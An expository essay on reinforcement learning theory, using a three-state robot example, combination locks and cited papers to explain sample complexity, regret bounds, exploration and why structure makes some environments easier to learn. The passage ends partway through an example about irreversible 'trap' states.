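# Why learning is easy in some environments and hard in others: structure, sample efficiency and worst-case analysis in reinforcement learning

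## Environments, policies and the cost of learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, learns to act by trial and error. After each action, the learner receives a new situation and a numerical reward from its surroundings, called the environment. Over many rounds, it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers have trained game-playing programs and robot controllers this way, and they now use the method to refine large language models after their initial training. Trials can be expensive and slow, and in medicine they can harm patients, so much of the theory concerns how many trials a learner needs. That number varies enormously between environments. Researchers explain why in terms based on the Markov decision process, a mathematical object that came out of operations research in the 1950s.

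### A robot with three places to be

A Markov decision process (MDP) has S states, A actions, a probability for each possible next state, and a reward. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. In the episodic version, the learner acts for H steps (the horizon) and then the environment starts over. Each run is an episode, and K is the number of episodes. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) covers this version at length and allows the rules to change from step to step, so the learner has to learn about the same state separately at step 1 and at step 3.

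A small robot has three states (dock, corridor, depot) and two actions (wait, go). Each episode starts in the dock and lasts three steps. Waiting keeps the robot where it is and earns a reward of 0.1 in the dock, 1 in the depot and nothing in the corridor. Going never earns a reward. It takes the robot from the dock to the corridor, and from the depot to the dock. From the corridor, it leads to the depot with probability 0.8 and back to the dock with probability 0.2. These rewards are averages, and individual rewards vary around them with a standard deviation of about 1.

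A policy is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, in each state at each step. Its value function V gives the expected total reward from a state onward if the robot follows the policy. Its Q-function gives the expected total reward from taking a particular action in that state and following the policy afterwards. V* and Q* are these functions for the optimal policy.

Anyone who knows the rules can compute Q* by working backwards. At the last step it is just the immediate reward. At any earlier step,

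Q*(state, action) = immediate reward + average of V*(next state),

where V* of a state is the larger of its two Q*-values. At step 2 in the corridor, for instance, going earns nothing at once, then leads to the depot (worth 1 at step 3) with probability 0.8 and to the dock (worth 0.1) with probability 0.2, which makes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. At step 1 in the dock, going leads to that corridor and is therefore worth 0.82, while waiting is worth 0.1 now plus 0.2 for two more steps of waiting.

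| State and action | Q* at step 1 | Q* at step 2 | Q* at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock, wait | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Dock, go | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor, wait | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor, go | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Depot, wait | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Depot, go | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |

The optimal policy chooses the action with the larger entry in each state. The robot leaves the dock at step 1, but stays if it is there at step 2 or 3, because too little time remains to reach the depot and collect. The policy's value from the start is 0.82, compared with 0.19 for a robot that chooses its action by a fair coin toss at every step.

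### Counting trials and counting losses

The learner does not have this table, so it has to learn by interacting with the environment. Sample complexity is the number of interactions it needs before it can return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a near-optimal policy, meaning one whose value is within ε of the best. Regret is the total reward lost during learning, compared with acting optimally from the start. Each episode adds the gap between 0.82 and the value of the policy the robot followed, so a coin-tossing episode adds 0.63.

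The two measures can favour opposite behaviour. Suppose the robot knows everything except which action is better in the dock at step 3. The two actions' average rewards differ by 0.1, and with noise of size 1 it takes on the order of 1/0.1² = 100 visits to tell them apart. A robot that otherwise follows the optimal policy is in the dock at step 3 only when the corridor sends it back, which happens in one episode in five, so it needs about 500 episodes. Its regret over that time is at most 0.02 per episode, or 10 in total. A robot that waits in the dock through steps 1 and 2 is there at step 3 every time and needs only about 100 episodes, but it loses at least 0.52 per episode, so its regret exceeds 50.

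*Beyond No Regret* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2021) proves a general version of this on an MDP that also has three states and two actions. If the best first action leads to some state with probability p, and the actions there differ in value by Δ, any low-regret learner needs on the order of 1/(pΔ²) episodes to identify the better action there. The paper's algorithm, which deliberately visits uncertain states and accepts the lost reward, needs on the order of 1/Δ² episodes. The ratio between the two grows without limit as p approaches zero. However, a mistake in a rarely visited state does little damage. In the robot example, a wrong choice at the dock at step 3 lowers the policy's value by 0.02, which matters for a tolerance of 0.01 but not for one of 0.05.

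Low regret still yields a good policy eventually. A policy picked at random from the K used in training has an expected shortfall equal to the average regret per episode. If total regret grows like √(CK) for some constant C, then C/(ε²δ²) episodes are enough to keep the shortfall within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This dependence on δ is poor. *Closing the Log Gap* (2026) notes that a mixture of all K policies keeps the original confidence level, but most definitions require a single policy.

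Neither measure captures everything one might care about. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, point out that regret cannot distinguish a few disastrous episodes from many slightly poor ones, which is a serious gap if the episodes are patients. A guarantee at tolerance ε, for its part, permits a learner to stay ε/2 short of the optimum for ever. They also proved that no algorithm can, on every two-armed slot-machine problem, both keep its expected regret growing more slowly than K and make only finitely many errors larger than a small ε. Slow-growing regret forces the learner to go on rechecking the arm that looks worse, and each recheck may be an error. (Their result counts bad episodes, an older meaning of "sample complexity"; *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) sets it beside the one defined above, which counts episodes until the learner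 stops and returns a policy.)

### The learner makes its own data

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples, such as labelled images, and can score every candidate classifier on the same fixed collection of examples, gathered in advance. *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Chaudhry and Ren's notes on a lecture by the theorist Sham Kakade, identifies this reuse as what makes generalization possible. The number of examples needed to find a nearly best member of a finite hypothesis class, the set of candidates the learner considers, grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class. Going from a thousand candidates to a million only doubles the number of examples needed.

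A reinforcement learner sees only the results of its own actions. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use the example of a doctor, who observes how a patient responds to the prescribed treatment but never how the same patient would have responded to another. This limits how much data from one policy can be reused to evaluate others. If the robot chooses between two actions by coin toss for three steps, an episode matches the choices of any given deterministic policy with probability 1/8, so only about one episode in eight bears directly on that policy. With A actions and H steps, the proportion falls to one in A^H. Chaudhry and Ren describe a method whose sample requirement contains the factor A^H, multiplied by the familiar logarithm. For two actions and thirty steps, A^H exceeds a billion.

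Rewards may also come late. Going from the dock at step 1 gives up a sure 0.1 and earns nothing until step 3, if then. The credit assignment problem is to decide which of several earlier actions deserves the credit for a reward. This would be much harder if the learner saw only the episode's total reward, because it would then have to compare whole policies, and even this robot has 512 deterministic ones. Foster and Rakhlin stress that the learner also observes the states and rewards along the way. It can therefore break the problem into the 18 entries of the table and fill them in, starting from the last step. Late rewards pose little difficulty for a learner that knows the rules, but they become a serious obstacle when it must discover the rules by acting.

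### Reaching, estimating and generalizing

Three difficulties hide in that discovery, and they respond to different remedies.

One difficulty is reaching the states where there is something to learn. In random exploration, the learner either chooses actions by coin toss or follows its current best guess and occasionally substitutes a random action. The coin-tossing robot reaches the depot and waits there in one episode out of ten (½ × ½ × 0.8 × ½), which is tolerable. Each further corridor that required another "go" would at least halve the rate, and in the combination lock, a chain of states where a single wrong action forfeits the reward, the rate shrinks exponentially with H. The layout matters as much as the distance. Chaudhry and Ren describe a maze that a walker explores well enough with uniform random moves, but where a walker five times more likely to step left than right takes exponentially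 long to reach the goal.

Strategic exploration chooses actions in order to reduce uncertainty. The standard method, called optimism, scores each action by its estimated value plus a bonus that shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n tries, then takes the action with the highest score. If the robot has waited at step 1 a hundred times and values waiting at 0.3, the score for waiting is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If it has gone four times and found nothing, the score for going is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, so it goes again. If going fails several more times, waiting will have the higher score. If going succeeds, its estimated value rises. Kearns and Singh showed in 1998 that a number of samples polynomial in S, A, H and 1/ε is enough, using an algorithm that plans its way out of the regions it has already learned. The theory leaves little doubt that deliberate exploration can be exponentially better than chance, but Foster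 and Rakhlin, who devote much of a monograph to it, say it remains unclear whether this is often true in practice.

A learner with a simulator (which papers call a generative model) can sample the outcome of any action in any state without first having to reach that state. For example, it can place the robot in the depot at step 3 and see what reward it gets for waiting. Simulators of this sort exist for games, robots and self-driving cars. Theorists also assume access to a simulator because, as Chen and colleagues explain, this isolates the part of the problem that would remain even without the need to explore.

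The first remaining task is to estimate values precisely enough to rank the actions. Telling apart two actions whose values differ by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² tries, and Δ depends on what the learner does afterwards. If the robot chooses its actions by coin toss after its first move, going is worth 0.205 and waiting 0.175, so the ranking is right but the gap is only 0.03. If it acts optimally after its first move, the gap is 0.52, and the comparison needs about 1/300 as many episodes at the same noise level. But it can act optimally later only if it has already learned the later steps, which is why the algorithm of Wagenmaker and colleagues starts at the last step and works backwards.

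The remaining difficulty is carrying knowledge from one state to another. A tabular learner keeps a separate entry for each state and cannot generalize between them. This hardly matters with three states, but if the robot has twenty on/off sensors whose readings have no bearing on its task, each place splits into about a million states, and the learner must treat every one as new. The usual remedy is function approximation, in which a formula or a neural network predicts values for states the learner has never visited. This works only if the values follow a pattern that the formula or network can express. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) treats function approximation as essential once the state space is large or continuous.

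These difficulties can occur separately. In an environment without randomness, estimation can be trivial while the only reward is hard to find because it lies at the end of a long chain of states. When each episode lasts one step and chance picks the state, as when patients arrive at a clinic, the learner does not have to choose actions to reach particular states. If there are many kinds of patient, nearly all the difficulty is in generalizing across them.

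### Equal size, unequal difficulty

S, A and H measure an environment's size but do not determine how hard it is to learn, even with one state and one step, where the learner only chooses between A slot machines. Chen and colleagues prove two bounds on the expected regret of a standard optimistic algorithm over K rounds. The first, 8√(AK log(K²/δ)), holds whatever the machines pay, where δ is a setting of the algorithm. The second is 10 log(K²/δ) times the sum of 1/Δ over the other machines, where Δ is each machine's gap from the best one. For the same algorithm and problem size, with two machines, a million rounds and δ = 0.1, the first bound is roughly 62,000, while the second is about 600 if the machines differ by 0.5.

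Longer horizons widen the gap between easy and hard environments. Two environments might have identical S and A and last twenty steps, with one right and one wrong action at each step. In the first, every right action earns a small reward and a wrong one loses only that step's reward, so an agent acting at random soon learns which actions are right. In the second, the only reward comes after twenty right actions in a row, which an agent acting at random achieves about once in a million episodes.

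A theorist who knows only S, A and H has to assume the worse of the two. This is the minimax approach, which Foster and Rakhlin describe as a game in which the theorist chooses the algorithm that performs best when the environment is the least favourable one in a stated class. The result is a worst-case bound. An instance-dependent bound, like the one with the gaps, also uses properties of the particular environment. Which properties of an environment, besides its size, determine how many trials it takes to learn, and how many of the environments people care about have them?

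## What worst-case bounds say and how they are proved

Worst-case bounds in reinforcement learning can be polynomial or exponential, depending on how the learner explores and whether the number of states is limited. With strategic exploration, the best possible worst-case regret over K episodes is of order √(SAH³K), up to logarithmic factors and for large enough K. This grows only polynomially with the number of states S, the number of actions A and the horizon H, so the bound is useful when S is fairly small. With random exploration, the amount of experience needed in the worst case grows like A^H, which is about 10^30 for two actions and a hundred steps. The same exponential growth applies to every learner if nothing limits the number of states.

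### The combination lock

A combination lock rewards only one sequence of H actions, here with a reward of 1 at the end. It can produce either answer, depending on how many states it has. In the chain version from the previous section, which Foster and Rakhlin analyse, a wrong action ends the episode immediately. Such a lock with a hundred steps has only 100 states in which the learner has to choose.

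A learner that chooses between two actions by coin toss opens that lock once in 2^100 episodes on average. A learner that usually takes the action it thinks best, and occasionally a random one, does no better, because it has nothing to base its guess on until it gets its first reward. The same method is tolerable on slot machines, where its regret grows like K^(2/3) instead of √K.

An optimistic learner assumes that any action it has never tried leads to the maximum reward. In the first state it picks one of the two untried actions. If that ends the episode, it takes the other action next time. Otherwise it reaches the next state, which has two more untried actions, and picks again. It fails at most once in each state, so it opens the lock by the 101st episode. This works because the learner plans with its optimistic values. An untried action at step 60 raises the estimated value of the whole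 path leading there. The learner therefore repeats 59 actions that have never earned it any reward in order to try the sixtieth.

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) compares methods on a similar chain of length N. Methods that do not plan their exploration ahead need on the order of 2^N episodes, while optimistic methods need on the order of N. A randomized method also needs on the order of N episodes. Before each episode, it draws a Q-function that is plausible given the data so far, then acts as though that function were correct.

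### A lock with a state for every sequence

Now suppose that a wrong action has no visible effect. Each action leads to a different new state, so the states form a tree with A branches at each point, and the learner finds out only at the end whether it has earned the reward. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, use this tree to determine almost exactly how many steps are needed in the worst case for deterministic environments. They count the steps until an algorithm has at least an even chance of returning an optimal policy. One algorithm needs at most H⌈A^H/2⌉ steps in any deterministic environment (the brackets mean rounding up). For every algorithm, there is a deterministic environment in which it needs at least H(⌈A^H/2⌉ − 1) steps.

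The upper bound comes from brute-force search. In a deterministic environment, the learner only has to find a good sequence of actions. It can try a random half of the A^H sequences and keep the best. That half contains an optimal sequence with probability at least ½.

The lower bound comes from comparing all the possible locks, which have identical states and transitions and differ only in which action sequence is rewarded. With two actions and three steps, there are eight locks. A deterministic algorithm has to start with the same sequence on all of them, because it has no data to tell them apart. That sequence opens one lock and earns zero on the other seven. Those seven have produced identical data, so the algorithm tries the same second sequence on each of them. If it stops after two episodes, it has opened two locks and must return the same policy for the remaining six. That policy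 is right for only one of them, so the algorithm succeeds on three locks out of eight. It needs a third episode to succeed on half, which makes nine steps in all, matching the formula's 3 × (4 − 1).

Randomizing the algorithm does not help. If a randomized algorithm succeeded with probability at least ½ on every lock, then for some fixed outcome of its coin tosses it would succeed on at least half the locks, and the counting argument rules that out.

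By the same argument, a learner with two actions and a hundred steps needs about 6 × 10^29 episodes. A computer running a billion episodes per second would take 20 trillion years. Optimistic exploration doesn't help, because it gives every untried branch the same high score, so the learner still tries one sequence after another.

| Hundred-step lock, two actions | Random exploration | Optimistic exploration |
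|---|---|---|
| Chain (100 states) | about 2^100 episodes | at most 101 episodes |
| Tree (about 2^100 states) | about 2^100 episodes | about 2^99 episodes |

The two locks have the same actions and winning sequence, but the learner gains far more information from a failure on the chain. If the first action ends the episode there, the learner can discard the half of all sequences that begin with that action, whereas a failed episode in the tree eliminates only the sequence that was tried.

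### How bonuses limit the loss

Where chance plays a part, one try no longer settles what an action does, so the learner needs the gradually shrinking bonus from the previous section. The standard algorithm of this kind is upper confidence bound value iteration (UCBVI), for which Belomestny and colleagues give a short analysis. Before each episode, it estimates the next-state probabilities from the frequencies observed so far. It then computes Q-values backwards from the last step, as in the robot example, but adds to each reward a bonus

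b = 2H √(ln(SAHK/δ) / N),

where N is the number of times the learner has taken that action in that state at that step. It caps every estimate at H, the most an episode can pay when each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and follows the policy that looks best.

The bonus b is just large enough that, with high probability, it covers the sampling error in the estimated average of V* over the next states, for all states, actions, steps and episodes at once. When it does, the estimates never fall below the true optimal values. The proof works backward from the last step, where the claim is immediate. At each earlier step, the next step's estimates are already at least the optimal values, and the bonus makes up for any error in the estimated probabilities.

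The theorist can now bound the regret without knowing the optimal policy. The optimal value is at most the learner's optimistic estimate, so an episode's loss is at most the gap between that estimate and what the learner's policy earns on average. This gap consists of the bonuses and estimation errors along the learner's path. A large loss is therefore possible only if the learner enters parts of the environment it has rarely tried, and each visit reduces the bonus there.

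The total is a matter of arithmetic. Leaving out logarithms, the n-th visit to a combination of step, state and action adds about H/√n, and N visits add at most 2H√N. There are HSA combinations, and K episodes distribute HK visits among them. The sum is largest when the visits spread evenly, K/(SA) to each combination, which gives HSA × 2H√(K/(SA)) = 2√(H⁴SAK). (The simplest proof loses a further factor of √S on the estimation errors, and a more careful one recovers it.)

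This bound is still too large by a factor of √H. The bonus allows for a swing of size H in future reward at every step, but an episode's total reward lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most of order H², and the variances of the individual steps add up to that total. A bonus based on the estimated variance uses this fact to reduce the regret bound to √(H³SAK), up to logarithmic factors.

### A bandit hidden in an MDP

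To show that no algorithm can do better, *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* embeds a large slot-machine problem (a "bandit") in an MDP. Each episode starts in a waiting state, where the learner may stay for up to a third of the horizon. When it leaves, it descends through a branching tree to a leaf of its choice and takes one more action there. That action leads either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step during the last part of the episode, or to a bad state, which gives none. The chance of reaching the good state is ½, except that one action, at one leaf and one particular step, raises it to ½ + ε′. Rewards start only after the latest possible arrival, so the learner loses none by waiting.

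The learner chooses among H/3 departure times, at least S/4 leaves and A actions. That makes at least HSA/12 combinations, each of which behaves like a separate slot machine, or arm. An episode passes through only one leaf, so it tests only one arm.

The learner has to test each arm separately. To see why, we can compare a reference environment, where every arm succeeds with probability ½, with one where arm i is the good one. The two produce the same data except when the learner pulls arm i, which acts like a fair coin in the first and a slightly biased one in the second. Detecting that bias takes on the order of 1/ε′² tosses, so an algorithm that pulls arm i far fewer times must behave almost identically in both. But when arm i is good, the algorithm has to return a policy that pulls it more than half the time, and in the reference environment the returned policy can do this for at most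 one arm. So for nearly every arm, the algorithm has to behave differently in the two environments, which requires pulling that arm about 1/ε′² times.

The good state gives reward for a number of steps proportional to H, so a policy within ε of the best has to exploit a bias ε′ of order ε/H. Detecting that bias takes on the order of H²/ε² pulls per arm. The cube of H appears because there are about HSA arms, which brings the total to order H³SA/ε² episodes, multiplied by log(1/δ). For regret, the most damaging bias is slightly too small to detect in K episodes, so ε′ is of order √(HSA/K). The learner then loses about Hε′ in most episodes, for a total regret of order √(H³SAK).

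One of the three factors of H comes from the departure times, which matter only because the environment's rules may change from step to step. With the same rules at every step, the waiting state serves no purpose and the bound drops to √(H²SAK). The other two factors come from the scale of the rewards, since an episode's total reward can be as large as H. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rules fixed and caps an episode's total reward at 1. Its algorithm has regret of order √(SAK) + S⁸A³, up to logarithms, which does not depend on H at all. With ten states and two actions, the second term dominates until about 3 × 10^16 episodes, but the result suggests that a long horizon does not in itself make a small environment hard in the worst case.

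### Matching the bound for every K

For several years, the guarantees matched the lower bound only when the learner had an enormous amount of data. A learner can lose at most H per episode, so the complete lower bound is on the order of the smaller of √(SAH³K) and HK, which are equal at K = SAH. With a million states, two actions and a hundred steps, that is 2 × 10^8 episodes. The original guarantee for UCBVI became optimal only at S³AH³, or 2 × 10^24 episodes, and later work reduced this to 2 × 10^16. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) then proved a guarantee that matches the lower bound for every K, up to logarithmic factors.

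The obstacle was that the algorithm uses the same data to estimate the next-state probabilities and to compute the values it averages with them, so the two are statistically dependent. The usual bounds on sampling error require independence. Earlier proofs replaced the estimated values with the optimal values V*, which are fixed, and bounded the difference separately. That difference becomes small only once the estimates are already good, so the resulting bounds were tight only with a lot of data.

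Zhang and colleagues changed the algorithm to update its estimate for a given state, action and step only when the number of visits reaches a power of two, using only the data collected since the previous update. Each estimate then changes at most about log₂K times. They call the full record of when these updates happen a profile. For any profile fixed in advance, the estimates at one step are independent of the values computed from later steps, so the usual concentration bounds apply.

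The actual profile depends on the data, so the proof has to cover every possible profile. This adds a term proportional to the logarithm of the number of profiles. That logarithm is about SAH times some logarithmic factors, which is small enough that it does not weaken the final bound. If the algorithm updated after every episode, as UCBVI does, the number of possible histories could grow exponentially with K, and the resulting bound would be too loose.

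In 2026, *Closing the Log Gap* removed the logarithmic factors for sufficiently large K, with an algorithm whose expected regret is at most a constant times √(H³SAK). A standard bonus carries a fixed factor of about log K under the square root, because it has to prevent underestimates in every episode. The new algorithm lets this factor shrink as visits accumulate. Its estimates therefore sometimes fall below the true values, and most of the proof bounds the regret this adds.

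### A million states, then 2^100

Suppose there are two actions, an episode lasts a hundred steps with a total reward of up to 100, and the learner must find a policy within 1 of the best. With a million states, H³SA/ε² is 2 × 10^12 episodes. The proved lower bound has a small constant in front, and at 95 percent confidence it requires at least 1.7 billion episodes on average in the hardest environment. At a billion episodes per second, 2 × 10^12 episodes take about half an hour, compared with 20 trillion years for the tree-shaped lock.

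A display with a hundred on/off pixels has 2^100 states. The same formula gives about 2.5 × 10^36 episodes, far more than exhaustive search would need if the environment were deterministic. The regret guarantee is no more useful, because until K exceeds SAH, about 2.5 × 10^32 episodes, it only limits regret to order HK, which a learner that ignores all its data also achieves. Optimism still works as designed, but the learner almost always has somewhere untried to go, and a tabular learner has no grounds for preferring one untried state to another.

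The paper that introduced the hard family also combines the two results in a single lower bound. For four or more actions, this general bound replaces the S in the earlier one with the smaller of S and A^(H/3−2). While S is the smaller, the bound is polynomial. Once S exceeds A^(H/3−2), adding states makes no difference, because the tree would be too deep to descend in the time available, and the bound grows exponentially with H. The exponent contains H/3 because the construction reserves one third of the episode for waiting and another third for collecting rewards.

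A learner can therefore avoid needing exponentially many samples only if experience in one state gives it information about others. Some assumptions that link states in this way are still too weak, since exponential lower bounds exist even for some problems in which Q* is a linear function of known features.

### Hard environments need not be common

These lower bounds all show that every algorithm does badly in at least one environment. The proof for locks also shows that any algorithm that stops short of the required number of episodes fails on more than half of the A^H locks, so hard cases are typical within that family. But Laidlaw and colleagues built the family so that a failed sequence would reveal nothing about any other, and their proof does not show how many games, robots or clinics are like that.

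The upper bounds don't estimate how much experience an algorithm typically needs either. Zhang and colleagues note that algorithms often do much better in practice than their worst-case guarantees, and they prove smaller bounds for their own algorithm in favourable cases, such as nearly deterministic environments. The difference can be extreme even with random exploration. Laidlaw and colleagues found that two widely used deep learning algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million steps to learn the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, whereas the A^H formula gives about 10^25.

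## The argument that worst-case bounds overlook structure

Researchers often explain results like the one for Freeway by arguing that worst-case bounds ignore the regularities of real environments. The argument has four premises:

1. A worst-case bound for given S, A and H covers every transition table of that size, meaning every way of assigning next states to the combinations of state and action.
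2. The tables that make the bound large are ones in which knowing one entry gives no information about the others.
3. Real environments obey rules that hold across many states.
4. A learner can exploit those rules, and then needs far fewer trials.

If all four hold, the size of a real environment reveals little about how long it takes to learn.

*Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) makes this argument with the example of a production line where, within one time step, each machine affects only its direct neighbours. With 20 machines in four possible conditions each, the line has 4^20 states, about a trillion. But a machine's next condition depends on at most three machines, itself included, so for each action the learner has at most 20 × 4³ = 1,280 cases to learn about.

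Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, made the argument in a forum exchange titled *How important are MDPs for AGI (Safety)?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability). The opening post played down the usefulness of finite-state MDPs for understanding such systems. Their main benefit, according to the post, is that an agent never has to evaluate the same plan twice, whereas an advanced agent would avoid evaluating most plans even once. Kosoy suspected that the post considered only algorithms with something like a uniform prior over transition tables. A prior is the set of probabilities a learner assigns to possible environments before it has any data. A learner with a uniform prior can find out about a state only by visiting it, but one with a richer prior can learn much faster if the environment really is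 drawn from that prior. Kosoy expects a generally intelligent agent to detect patterns, and therefore to follow a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to environments with short descriptions.

### Eighty million bits

A learner without such knowledge is slow because it has to learn each transition separately. Suppose an environment is deterministic and has a million states and four actions. Leaving rewards aside, its table has four million entries. Each entry is one of a million possible next states, which takes about 20 bits to specify, so the table holds about 80 million bits. If all tables are equally likely, this is also the entropy of the environment. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) interprets that entropy as the expected number of bits needed to identify the environment. The learner observes one next state per step, which gives it at most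 20 bits. It therefore needs at least about four million steps to identify the table, one for each entry, however well it chooses its actions.

A learner can often act well without knowing the whole table, so the count is not a lower bound on sample complexity. The proofs in the previous section obtain a lower bound by making one unknown entry decisive and giving no clue to where it is. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* reports that older proofs used S slot-machine problems played in parallel, where solving one does not help with the others. Osband and Van Roy generalize premise 2 in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014). Their eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of queries in which no answer is settled by the earlier ones. For a finite table, it is at most the number of entries, and it equals that number when the entries are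 independent.

Prior knowledge can shrink the count enormously. Lu and colleagues mention an agent whose designer knows that it will face one of a fixed list of arcade games. With a thousand games on the list, 10 bits are enough to identify the right one, however many screens each game has. (Collecting those bits can still be slow, since the code of the hundred-step combination lock is only 100 bits long.)

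### Which environments are the real ones?

Premise 3 is vague about what "real environments" are, and without a definition the argument fails. If every table is equally likely, the entries are independent, and after any amount of experience all million outcomes of an untried action remain equally likely. A learner that expects similar states to behave alike will do better on tables where they do, but worse on the others, so on average it predicts untried entries no better than a learner that expects the opposite. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) make the same point in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* about learners that face a stream of separate decisions. They note that if an adversary picks the correct action at random each time, no learner can do better than guessing.

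However, the uniform average is a strange standard. There are about 2^79,700,000 tables of this size but fewer than 2^79,000,000 descriptions shorter than 79 million bits, so fewer than one table in 2^700,000 has a description even one percent shorter than the full list of entries. Every deterministic game of this size whose program fits into a megabyte (8 million bits) is among them. Premise 3 is therefore almost certainly true of anything people have programmed, in the weak sense that the table has a great deal of regularity. Clinics and factories have no program to measure, so for them the premise rests on the ordinary experience that similar things tend to behave similarly.

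This still leaves open which regularities a learner should expect. A simplicity prior is one answer, and the neighbour rule on the production line is a much narrower one. A theorist has to choose which regularities to assume before stating a theorem, and that choice largely determines how strong the theorem is.

### A game without its familiar cues

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people gain from regularities they already know. They built a small platform game in which the player must fetch a key and then reach a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and a pink enemy. They then redrew the graphics in several ways without changing the underlying structure, the reward or the shortest solution. For each version, they recruited a different group of 120 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace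 for small jobs. The players had up to 30 minutes and earned a dollar for finishing. They knew to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but not what the goal was.

| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Background textures that disguise platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
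| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Disguised platforms and ladders, no two alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Redrawing a state changes its appearance but not where the actions lead, so a bound in terms of S, A and H is the same for every row, yet the average times differ by a factor of eleven. General expectations mattered more than specific ones. Players lost more time when they could not tell objects from background, or could not rely on similar things behaving similarly, than when they could not recognise a key. In the original game nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of the 120 players did.

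In the last version, the players' movements looked almost random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game, which is what a tabular learner does. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay to $2.25. If the 20-minute average leaves out those who quit, it understates the difficulty.

The redrawn games might simply have been harder to see. To check this, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning algorithm on similar versions of a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for it. The algorithm gives itself extra reward for reaching situations it predicts badly. It needed about four million actions to solve the small game, where people had needed about 3,000. Hiding the meaning of objects, their location or the climbable surfaces made no significant difference to it. But it took nearly twice as long when similar-looking things no longer behaved alike.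 The researchers put this down to its convolutional network, which applies the same filters to every part of the image and so has an expectation of visual similarity built in. (These are averages over five successful runs per version.)

This is good evidence for premise 4, at least for learners who already have the right knowledge. It is weaker evidence for premise 3, because the researchers designed the game and drew its key to look like a key. Natural environments have no such designer, although some of the expectations that mattered most also apply outside games. For example, infants of about two months already seem to treat objects as connected wholes.

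### Knowing the right rules

Premise 4 requires that the learner either knows the rules or can discover them from little data. In the production line example, it knows them. Both algorithms that Osband and Van Roy analyse need as input which machines influence which. One of them, posterior sampling, draws a complete environment from its current beliefs before each episode and follows the policy that would be optimal there. Its guarantee holds on average over environments drawn from the prior, so it does not cover an environment that the prior excludes.

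Wrong assumptions about a game can slow players more than having no assumptions. Players who saw misleading pictures took 6.1 minutes, compared with 4.3 for those who saw only plain blocks. Dubey and colleagues also made a simple game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in the empty space. Thirty people walked straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

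A learner can also manage with a crude summary of its environment. In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) object that the usual bounds depend on the number of environment states, which is effectively infinite for an agent that uses the World Wide Web. Their agent instead keeps track of a small set of internal states. The time it needs grows polynomially with the number of internal states and with the time it takes to evaluate the best policy based on them, but does not depend on the complexity of the environment. However, the agent permanently loses some reward per step, and this loss is larger the worse the internal states are at predicting future reward.

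In one of their simulations, the agent runs a service station and notices only whether a customer is present. How many customers come depends on the slowest service that any of the last dozen customers received. The agent still learns that the faster, more expensive service pays off, because it brings in more customers. Its designers gave it a summary of its history that was good enough for this task. With an unsuitable summary, it would keep losing reward no matter how much experience it had.

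### What a guarantee is worth

The danger of wrong assumptions is also the best reason to keep worst-case guarantees. Suppose that machines 3 and 17 on the production line share a power supply without the learner knowing. A learner that considers only effects between neighbours rules out the true environment from the start, and no amount of data can correct this. A tabular learner would eventually find the connection. Where a bad policy could kill people or destroy a factory, an engineer may reasonably accept slower learning in exchange for a guarantee with fewer assumptions, as long as the number of states is small enough for the guarantee to be meaningful.

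A worst-case bound can also take structure into account. The second algorithm in Osband and Van Roy has a guarantee that holds, with high probability, for every environment in which the influences follow the stated pattern. This is a worst-case bound over a much smaller class of environments. The four premises are therefore an argument against taking the worst case over all tables, but not against worst-case analysis itself.

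### Mistakes that cannot be undone

In another respect, the textbook class is too easy. Each episode starts afresh, so even the worst mistake ruins only one episode, whereas a crashed spacecraft cannot start again. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state a trap if, once the learner reaches it, regret grows in proportion to time whatever the learner does.

Kosoy's example uses two worlds, and in each we can picture a robot that has to choose between two doors every day. In the first world, the left door gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the start, while the right door leads to a pit where the robot gets nothing, for ever. In the second world the doors are the other way round. On the first day the robot doesn't know which world it is in. If it goes left with probability p, then over a thousand days it can expect to lose at least 1,000(1 − p) in the first world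 and at least 1,000p in the second. One of these is at least 500, so no learner does well in both worlds.

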